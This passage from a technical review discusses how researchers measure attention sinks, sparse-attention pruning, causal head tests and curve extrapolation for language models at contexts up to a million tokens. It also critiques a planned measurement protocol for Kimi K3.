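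The search could easily miss a needle in a million tokens, because it selects halves by their first blocks. With blocks of 32 tokens and a k of 64, each half contains 256 blocks in the first round. Unless the needle is in the first block of its half, whether the search keeps that half depends on unrelated text. Checking the answer would reveal the failure, but fixing it requires a larger k, which takes more memory.

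Above 8,000 tokens, the pruned model also began to miss needles near the end of the context. Rosser and colleagues explain that later queries have more blocks to choose from, so keeping a fixed number k removes a larger fraction of them. Measuring recall by position in the pruned model could therefore show a preference for early evidence that the full model doesn't have. They also found different attention heads of interest at different context lengths, and they make no causal claims.

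### How much pruning a model tolerates

Stream's memory grows in proportion to length only if k can stay fixed, and Nawrot and colleagues' results suggest that it can't. When they kept one twentieth of the links, the average score fell by about 33 percent at 16K tokens, 26 percent at 32K and 20 percent at 64K. To hold the loss at 20 percent, they needed about one tenth of the links at 16K (roughly 1,600 tokens per query), one fifteenth at 32K (2,200) and one twentieth at 64K (3,300). The number of tokens needed per query therefore rises with length, though more slowly than length does.

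The tolerance also depends heavily on the task. Removing 95 percent of the links barely affected performance on questions about a single passage. Performance on tasks that asked for several facts dropped sharply when the methods kept between a tenth and a fifth of the links. With some methods, tasks that required following a chain of facts or covering the whole text already got worse when a third to a half of the links remained. A needle test, which asks about a single passage, can therefore make a sparse approximation look more accurate than it is on other tasks.

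The evidence at 128K is limited. Nawrot and colleagues tested only two of the six methods at that length, and they call for models with stronger long-context performance to settle the question.

*Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) reports RULER scores at 524K tokens. InfiniteHiP, which uses a hierarchical search related to Stream's, averaged 49.4, compared with 58.0 for full attention. On one multi-key needle task, it scored 10 and full attention scored 70. The full-attention model used dual chunk attention, which renumbers positions to keep distances within the trained range. With YaRN instead, full attention averaged only 3.6, so the choice of position method mattered far more than sparsity at this length. Each task had only 20 samples, so small differences on a single task mean little.

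### Retraining a model to attend sparsely

Draye and colleagues instead change the model so that there is less to measure. They give every link a gate that is either open or closed, with a probability of opening that depends on the query and key. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a set limit. This left GPT-2 with 0.22 percent of its links and a loss 0.02 above the original model's, and OLMo-7B with 0.44 percent of its links and a loss 0.04 above the original's.

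The resulting models are much easier to analyse. In a copying task, explaining 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer took 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original. Tracing how features influence one another through attention took minutes instead of hours.

Draye and colleagues compared a sparse Llama 3.2 1B, which keeps about 0.4 percent of its links, with a dense version. Both were trained on short sequences. In a preliminary test at 8,192 tokens, the sparse model found 91.9 percent of needles and the dense model found 91.8 percent. The researchers call interpretability at 64K to 128K tokens an open challenge for the field, and a million tokens is about eight times the upper end of that range.

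Even 0.4 percent is a lot of links at a million tokens. It comes to about 16 links per query at 8,192 tokens but 2,100 at 1,048,576, where the total is 2.2 billion links per head. The fraction would have to keep falling as the context grows for the number of links per query to stay the same.

The larger problem is that retraining produces a different model. On two tasks, only 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same in the sparse and the original GPT-2. For individual links, the overlap was 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. In the sparse model, attention to the first token fell to about zero from layer 5 onwards, so that model can't be used to study the original's attention sink. Draye and colleagues don't claim that the sparse model preserves the original circuits.

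The table compares the methods by accuracy, memory and the longest context in the published tests:

| Method | Accuracy | Memory | Longest context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage share from two log-sum-exps | Exact apart from rounding | 8.4 MB per head at a million tokens | 1M |
| Statistics inside the kernel | Exact apart from rounding | 22.5 KiB per measured token in Qwen3-8B | 35K in a whole model, 100K in one layer |
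| Sampled queries | Exact for each query; averages have a sampling error | 4.2 MB per query and head at a million tokens | 1M, for choosing Qwen2.5-1M's sparse pattern |
| Stream | Reproduces two tokens of the answer | 28,000 to 68,000 times less than full matrices | 20K |
| Sparse post-training | Same needle scores, but different heads | 0.2 to 0.4 percent of links | 8,192 |

### Causal tests and cached prefixes

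Researchers can't tell from any of these measurements whether a component affects the answer. To find out, they have to replace or disable its activations and run the model again. In the Qwen3-8B example, a run of a million tokens takes about 25 minutes, so testing all 1,152 heads one at a time would take 20 days for a single prompt.

Because of the causal mask, a change at one token doesn't affect the keys and values of earlier tokens. If researchers disable a head only while the model reads the question and answers it, they can process the document once, keep its 155 GB of keys and values, and rerun only the end. Attention for the last 100 tokens then takes about a five-thousandth of the computation of a full run, which is about 0.3 seconds. Testing all 1,152 heads this way would take about six minutes after the first run.

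The saving is smaller when the change comes earlier. After a change at depth x, the model has to repeat a fraction 1 − x² of the attention computation:

| Where the change begins | Attention to recompute |
|---|---|
| Depth 0.1 | 99% |
| Depth 0.5 | 75% |
| Depth 0.9 | 19% |
| Last 100 tokens | 0.02% |

Replacing a fact near the start of the document therefore takes almost as much compute as a new run. In hybrid models such as Kimi K3, a linear layer's state changes with every token, so researchers have to save a copy of it at the point where they want to restart.

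Using a cached prefix also limits what the test can show, because a head may have copied the fact into the hidden states of later tokens while the model was reading the document. Disabling that head only at the end leaves those copies in the cache, so recall may survive even if the head was essential earlier. Only a full run with the head disabled can rule out that earlier role.

Attribution patching takes less compute to choose which heads to test. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of every component at once, from two forward runs and one backward run. Dao describes the backward pass of attention as needing five matrix multiplications and the forward pass two, so the backward run would take about as long as two and a half forward runs. The total would be about four and a half forward runs, or two hours instead of 20 days. The backward run also needs 309 GB of stored hidden states,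 or extra time to recompute them. The estimate assumes that effects are roughly linear, an assumption that can fail when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. It is therefore practical to rank the heads this way and then disable the top few in full runs.

### Closed models

All of these measurements require a model's weights. For closed models such as GPT-5.5, outsiders can see the answers and sometimes token probabilities, but they can't compute sink mass, attention entropy or outlier size, or find out which heads retrieve a fact.

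Researchers can still measure recall by position and run causal tests by editing the text. Deleting a passage and asking the question again shows whether the answer depended on that passage, and adding a near-copy of it shows how much competing content hurts recall.

Token probabilities make such tests more sensitive. If the probability of the right answer falls from 99 to 60 percent, the model will usually still answer correctly, so measuring only accuracy misses most of the change. When a service reports probabilities for only the most likely tokens and the right token isn't among them, outsiders know only that its probability is no higher than the lowest probability reported.

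A small open model can check a closed model's answers. Volodichev and colleagues had Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters read a context and another model's answer, then trained a classifier on the Qwen3 models' attention, hidden states and token probabilities to detect unsupported answers. On two of three benchmarks, the best classifier for the 4-billion-parameter model beat the strongest of nine language models used as judges, with F1 scores of 0.78 against 0.76 on one and 0.67 against 0.66 on the other. Because these signals come from the small model, they can help show that an answer lacks support in the context, but not how the closed model arrived at it. Checking an answer against a million-token context also requires a small model that can read a million tokens.

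## Predicting long-context behaviour from shorter measurements

Running a model on a million tokens is slow, so researchers often prefer to measure it at shorter lengths and extrapolate. But very different curves can fit the same short-context measurements, and some changes happen abruptly at lengths beyond those measured.

### A procedure for extrapolating

Only the length should differ between measurements, so the model's weights, position settings and reasoning mode have to stay fixed. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count records scattered through a long text. With five records, Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy was 36.7 percent at 1,000 tokens and 33.3 percent at 20,000 when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, its accuracy fell from 100 to 43.3 percent. Someone who tested only direct answers would have concluded that length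 has little effect on accuracy.

The next step is to choose which kind of length to vary, such as the token count or the distance to the evidence, because results for one may not apply to another. For example, *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) varied the length of the training window and found that performance peaked at an intermediate length. That curve can't predict how a finished model will handle longer inputs.

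Normalising a diagnostic can make it easier to extrapolate by removing much of the change that length causes by itself. In the ungated softmax models of Rizwan and colleagues' SinkProbe pilot, raw attention entropy rose from 1.63 at 96 tokens to 3.76 at 768. Perfectly even attention would have had an average entropy of 3.64 and 5.66 over the same queries, so the gap between measured entropy and that of even attention shrank only from 2.01 to 1.90.

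Each measured length should be a constant multiple of the previous one, such as double, because most candidate curves depend on the logarithm of length. Doubling from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens gives six lengths. If the six lengths were equally spaced instead, the second would be about 29,500 tokens, leaving a gap of almost three doublings after the first.

Researchers don't agree on which curve to fit, so several should be candidates. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), which tests models on physics data, fits an exponential decay to its scores, but cites other work that proposed a sigmoid or a straight line in the logarithm of context length. A power law may also need a constant for the level at which it flattens out. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out this constant can make the fitted exponent less than half its true size.

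The longest lengths should be left out of the fit and used to test it. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) fitted several decay laws to results at up to 64 lines and tested them at 128 and 256. It also refitted each law with one length left out at a time. For two Qwen models, an exponential law best predicted the results at the omitted lengths, with errors of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, that law underpredicted the 14-billion-parameter model's result at 128 lines by 0.06, and it was no longer always the best once a third model was included.

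Even if the fitted curve has the right form, its parameters may be too uncertain for a long extrapolation. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the fitted decay length was 69 lines, with an interval from 46 to 108. At 256 lines, an exponential with a decay length of 46 falls to 0.4 percent of its starting value, while one with a decay length of 108 falls to 9 percent.

Finally, researchers need to check that the same components cause the behaviour at each length. Shan and colleagues tested for this causal role at one length, about 10,000 tokens. Disabling 32 retrieval heads in Qwen3-8B changed its answers by an average of 54.5 percent of the original count, compared with 4.0 percent for random heads in the same layers. Repeating the test at several lengths would show whether these heads keep their role. If disabling them did less harm at longer lengths while the intact model's accuracy stayed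 the same, other components would have taken over, and a single curve across those lengths would combine two mechanisms.

### Five curves through the same sink masses

SinkProbe's pilot shows how quickly extrapolations can diverge. The average sink mass of its ungated softmax models was 0.316 at 96 tokens, 0.239 at 192 and 0.183 at 384. Extrapolations from these three values can be tested against the value at 768 tokens, which was 0.126.

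Three simple curves can each pass exactly through the values at 96 and 384 tokens, with different constants a and b:

$$\sigma = a\,T^{-b}, \qquad \ln\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma} = a - b\ln T, \qquad \sigma = a - b\ln T$$

These are a power law, a line for the log-odds, and a line for the sink mass itself. A power law plus a constant has three parameters, so it can also match the value at 192.

The last candidate curve comes from the dilution formula and assumes that attention scores stop changing after 384 tokens. Each doubling of the context length then halves the odds, a/(1−a), that a newly added query attends to the first token. The queries added between 192 and 384 tokens gave the first token an average share of 0.127 of their attention. If all heads are treated alike, the curve predicts that this share will fall to 0.068 for the queries added between 384 and 768 tokens.

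| Curve | At 192 tokens (measured: 0.239) | At 768 tokens (measured: 0.126) | At 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.240 | 0.139 | 0.008 |
| Power law plus a constant | Exact fit | 0.142 | 0.038 |
| Log-odds linear in log length | 0.243 | 0.135 | 0.004 |
| Sink mass linear in log length | 0.250 | 0.117 | −0.58 |
| Dilution with fixed scores | Exact fit | 0.125 | 0.0004 |

All five curves come within 0.017 of the measured value at 768 tokens. At a million tokens, the positive predictions differ by a factor of about 100. The linear curve reaches zero at about 2,600 tokens and gives an impossible negative value at a million.

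A good fit at short lengths was a poor guide to accuracy even at the next doubling. The power law plus a constant matched all three short measurements but had the largest error on the test value. The dilution curve came closest, but this may be luck, because the same rule applied one doubling earlier would have predicted 0.164 at 384 tokens, well below the measured 0.183.

Variation between training runs makes choosing a curve even harder. At 96 tokens, the three seeds' sink masses range from 0.089 to 0.455, a spread 14 times as wide as that of the five predictions at 768 tokens. Some of this variation would cancel out if each seed's sink mass declined in the same way, but Rizwan and colleagues' paper gives values for individual seeds only at 96 tokens. If all three followed the same power law, their sink masses at a million tokens would still range from 0.002 to 0.012. Fitting each seed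 separately would be better than fitting the average.

These numbers are not forecasts for Kimi K3 or any other real model. The pilot models are tiny, and their measurements cover only two doublings of context length before the test point, while the extrapolation from 384 to 1,048,576 tokens covers more than 11. The example shows only that curves that are almost indistinguishable over a short range can give completely different values when extended much further.

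### Breaks that a smooth curve misses

The most predictable break occurs around the length at which a model's training ends. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, tested versions of Llama-2-7B with different context limits on RULER. They used YaRN and a short period of further training to extend the original limit of 4K tokens. These are the scores in percent:

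| Context limit | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 82.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 64K | 79.4 | 64.7 | 59.3 | 53.0 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| 128K | 77.6 | 66.3 | 55.2 | 43.9 | 38.3 | 12.9 |

For the 64K version, extending a straight line through the scores at 4K and 32K, plotted against log context length, predicts 44 percent at 64K and 35 percent at 128K. The actual scores were 22.5 percent and zero. The sharp fall has already begun at the 64K limit, perhaps because such long distances between tokens are rare in training.

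Performance can also drop sharply well before the advertised limit. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score stayed near 0.55 up to 40 percent of its maximum length, or about 51,000 tokens, then fell to 0.302 at 50 percent and didn't recover. The study compared texts of different natural lengths from a mixed dataset, so some of the drop could come from harder questions among the longer texts. Testing the same questions with different amounts of neutral filler would help separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

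Measurements can change abruptly at the exact length where a model switches its position encoding. Phi-3-mini-128k changes its scaling factors at 4,096 tokens, so it needs a separate curve on each side of that length. Models with layers that attend to only a selected part of the context likewise need separate curves on each side of the length where selection begins. Running the same 4,000-token input through Phi-3-mini-128k with each set of factors would measure how much of the change comes from the switch alone.

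Shan and colleagues fitted curves to counting accuracy at short lengths, then used them with the same parameters to predict accuracy at longer lengths. The predictions were off by 44.0 points for Qwen and 18.4 for Gemma. They ran Qwen without YaRN, so unfamiliar position angles may explain part of its larger error.

Accuracy can also fall steeply when the underlying errors grow gradually. Shan and colleagues point out that if each of N retrieval steps fails independently with probability γ, the model gets the whole count right with probability (1−γ)^N. Suppose the failure rate doubles each time the context doubles:

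| Failure rate per step | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one record | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Accuracy with 20 records | 90% | 82% | 67% | 44% | 19% |

The failure rate follows a simple power law throughout, while accuracy with 20 records seems to collapse. It's therefore better to extrapolate the failure rate and calculate accuracy from it.

Attention can create a similar threshold, such as the 35 percent level in Liu's tests of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across Liu's five models, when the evidence's share of attention halved, the probability of the right answer fell by an average factor of between 2.6 and 16. If the probability were proportional to the share of attention, it would only have halved.

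Such a threshold can lie just beyond the tested lengths. In the earlier dilution example with a score margin of 12, the evidence's share of attention falls below 35 percent at about 302,000 tokens. Accuracy measured up to 128K would look flat, even though the share would already be falling. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) suggests fitting the inverse of the share, which under dilution rises roughly in a straight line with length. Its fits explained 91 to 94 percent of the variance for targets one to three positions back.

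The predicted threshold length is very sensitive to the margin. A margin of 11 gives about 111,000 tokens, and a margin of 13 gives about 822,000. The 35 percent level also applies to one small model, and Liu found that the threshold differs between models. A forecast for another model would therefore need that model's own threshold, which researchers could find at short lengths by adding competing content until the model fails.

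Large models also diverge beyond 128K tokens. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on several kinds of task at eight lengths from 8K to a million tokens. Up to 128K, scores fell roughly linearly with log length. Beyond that, some models dropped sharply while others held up. GPT-5.2's retrieval score averaged 88.2 up to 128K and 47.3 over the full range, which implies an average of about 42 between 128K and a million tokens.

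Overall scores fell by an average of 24.3 percent when Huang and colleagues extended the range of context lengths from 128K to a million tokens. The drop was 8.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5 percent for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Some of the largest drops may be due to limited context windows, because the researchers cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's window. Seven models moved at least two places in the ranking.

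On some tasks, accuracy doesn't drop sharply in this range. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded visual puzzles with other, unsolved puzzles. As the context grew from about 99,000 to 791,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2 to 42.0 percent and GPT-5.4's from 28.2 to 24.6 percent, but neither drop was statistically significant. GPT-5.4's score fell far more over a similar range on OpenAI's eight-needle retrieval test, so retrieval scores can't replace measurements on other tasks.

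### Published laws for context length

Most published laws for context length describe prediction loss, which usually improves as a model receives more text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that the loss on each token fell as a power law with its position, in models with contexts of 1,024 tokens. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, fitted a power law plus a constant at up to 32,768 tokens:

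$$L(c) = \left(\frac{\alpha}{c}\right)^{\beta} + \gamma$$

Here c is the context length, and each model size has its own α, β and γ. For the 70-billion-parameter model, doubling the context multiplies the part of the loss above γ by about 0.7. Five more doublings, from 32,768 to 1,048,576 tokens, would leave about 17 percent of that part. The power law may come from the text itself. According to *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), uncertainty about the next token falls as a power law with the number of preceding tokens.

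A model can have a smooth loss curve and still completely fail to retrieve distant text. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on long contexts, but with its original position encoding it couldn't make effective use of text more than 4,000 to 6,000 tokens back. They tested this by asking it to return the first sentence of its input. Yet on 32,768-token samples from books, its perplexity was only 3.6 percent higher than with a corrected encoding. Most tokens are predictable from nearby text, so losing access to distant text barely affects average loss.

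The law that Montgomery and colleagues propose predicts task accuracy instead:

$$P = \left[1-e^{-A(C/C_0)^{\alpha}}\right]\left[1-e^{-B(n/n_0)^{\beta}}\right]\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(n_{\max}-n)$$

C is the training compute, n is the prompt length and n_max is the context limit. The other symbols are fitted constants. The two factors in brackets rise and then level off, and the sigmoid cuts accuracy to almost zero beyond the limit. The paper prints the subtraction inside the sigmoid in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since that would penalise prompts within the limit.

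They refitted the law on prompts of up to 10,000 tokens and used it to predict the results for longer ones. The average errors were 0.017 for arithmetic, 0.067 for common-sense questions and 0.006 for translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The longest context limit was 131,072 tokens, so the test covered prompts of at most about 13 times the 10,000-token cutoff.

This success doesn't extend to retrieval. The prompts were longer because they contained more worked examples, up to 511, and extra examples soon stopped helping, so the law had to predict nearly constant performance. On RULER, the same models got worse with almost every doubling of context length before their limit. The law can't describe this decline because its predictions can only rise or level off within the limit.

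The penalty also depends on knowing where the break is. On the arithmetic task, the average error beyond the limit rose from 0.014 to 0.104 without the penalty. The researchers knew the limit because they had set it in training, but nobody could have supplied the location of an unexpected break this way.

Another recent law, from *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), predicts long-context performance from model size and training tokens. It was accurate for a model more than three times as large as any used to fit it, but it doesn't extrapolate over context length. In *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that the size of the training set determines an optimal context length, beyond which more context doesn't necessarily help. In the survey *Context Scaling*, Qiu (2026) concludes that the laws found so far each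 apply only to a particular mechanism or task.

### SinkProbe's plan for a million tokens

Rizwan and colleagues plan to measure Kimi K3 at a million tokens directly instead of extrapolating. Their protocol names seven lengths: 4,000, 32,000, 128,000, 256,000, 512,000, 768,000 and one million tokens. It also sets limits in advance for what counts as a fix, and treats anything between them as inconclusive:

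| Diagnostic | Fixed | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sink mass | Below 0.05 at every length | Above 0.20 at any length |
| Sink mass in the worst layer | Below 0.15 | Above 0.40 |
| Largest activation, averaged over layers | Below 150 | Above 600 |
| Recency gap | Within 5 points of zero | More than 15 points from zero |
| Recall at middle depth | Within 10 points of recall at the end | More than 25 points below it |

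Setting limits before the runs prevents the researchers from reinterpreting an inconvenient result. But the sink-mass limits don't account for dilution. A sink mass of 0.05 is about 25 times what uniform attention would give at 4,000 tokens and about 3,700 times at a million. A model can easily meet the limit at a million tokens while still having strong sinks, so the result at 4,000 tokens will probably determine the verdict. Limiting the ratio of sink mass to its value under uniform attention would make the longer runs more informative.

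The activation limits come from Qiu and colleagues' models, whose hidden states may be larger or smaller overall than Kimi K3's. Dividing each model's largest activation by its median would make the comparison fairer.

Two control models are to run alongside Kimi K3: an ordinary softmax model with a long window, and a model with gated attention but no linear layers. They should help separate the effect of the gate from that of the linear layers. However, released models like these also differ in training data, size and training length, which is why Rizwan and colleagues avoided comparing released models in their pilot.

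The number of test sequences follows from the usual formula for a 95 percent margin of error ε on a proportion:

$$n \ge \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

In the worst case, p = 0.5, a margin of error of 7 percentage points requires 196 sequences per depth. Eleven depths require 2,156 sequences, or 2.16 billion tokens at the longest length. A 5-point margin would require 4.24 billion tokens, and a 3-point margin would require 11.75 billion.

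The limit on the recency gap depends on the extra precision of a 3-point margin, although Rizwan and colleagues argue that none of their limits does. With evenly spaced depths, the first and last quarters contain three depths each, so the gap compares two groups of 588 sequences. If recall is near 50 percent, the gap's margin of error is 5.7 points, wider than the 5-point limit for a pass. A model with no recency gap would miss the limit in about 9 percent of tests, and across all seven lengths it would fail at least once almost half the time. The comparison of middle and end depths has a margin of 9.9 points, about as large as its 10-point limit.

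The protocol also underestimates how many tokens it needs. It puts the six shorter lengths at well under a fifth of the tokens for the longest, but one sequence at each of those six lengths adds up to 1.7 million tokens, compared with one million for a sequence at the longest. With 2,156 sequences at every length, the total is 5.8 billion tokens for each model. Nine lengths that double from about 4,000 to one million would take only 4.3 billion and would be much better for fitting curves, because the planned lengths include just two below 128,000. Sink mass and outlier size need far fewer sequences than recall does, so researchers could measure them first.

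Two of the protocol's checks could mislead. The first treats disagreement with published diagnostics at 128,000 tokens as a software fault, but Qiu and colleagues published only RULER scores at that length. The second attributes any change in the sign of the recency gap between neighbouring lengths to sampling error. However, Veseli and colleagues found that position preferences shift as the context window fills, and in the pilot the ungated model's gap went from −10.9 points at 96 tokens to +6.4 at 192. Repeating the measurement with new sequences would distinguish a real shift from noise.

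There appear to be no published results from the Kimi K3 runs yet.
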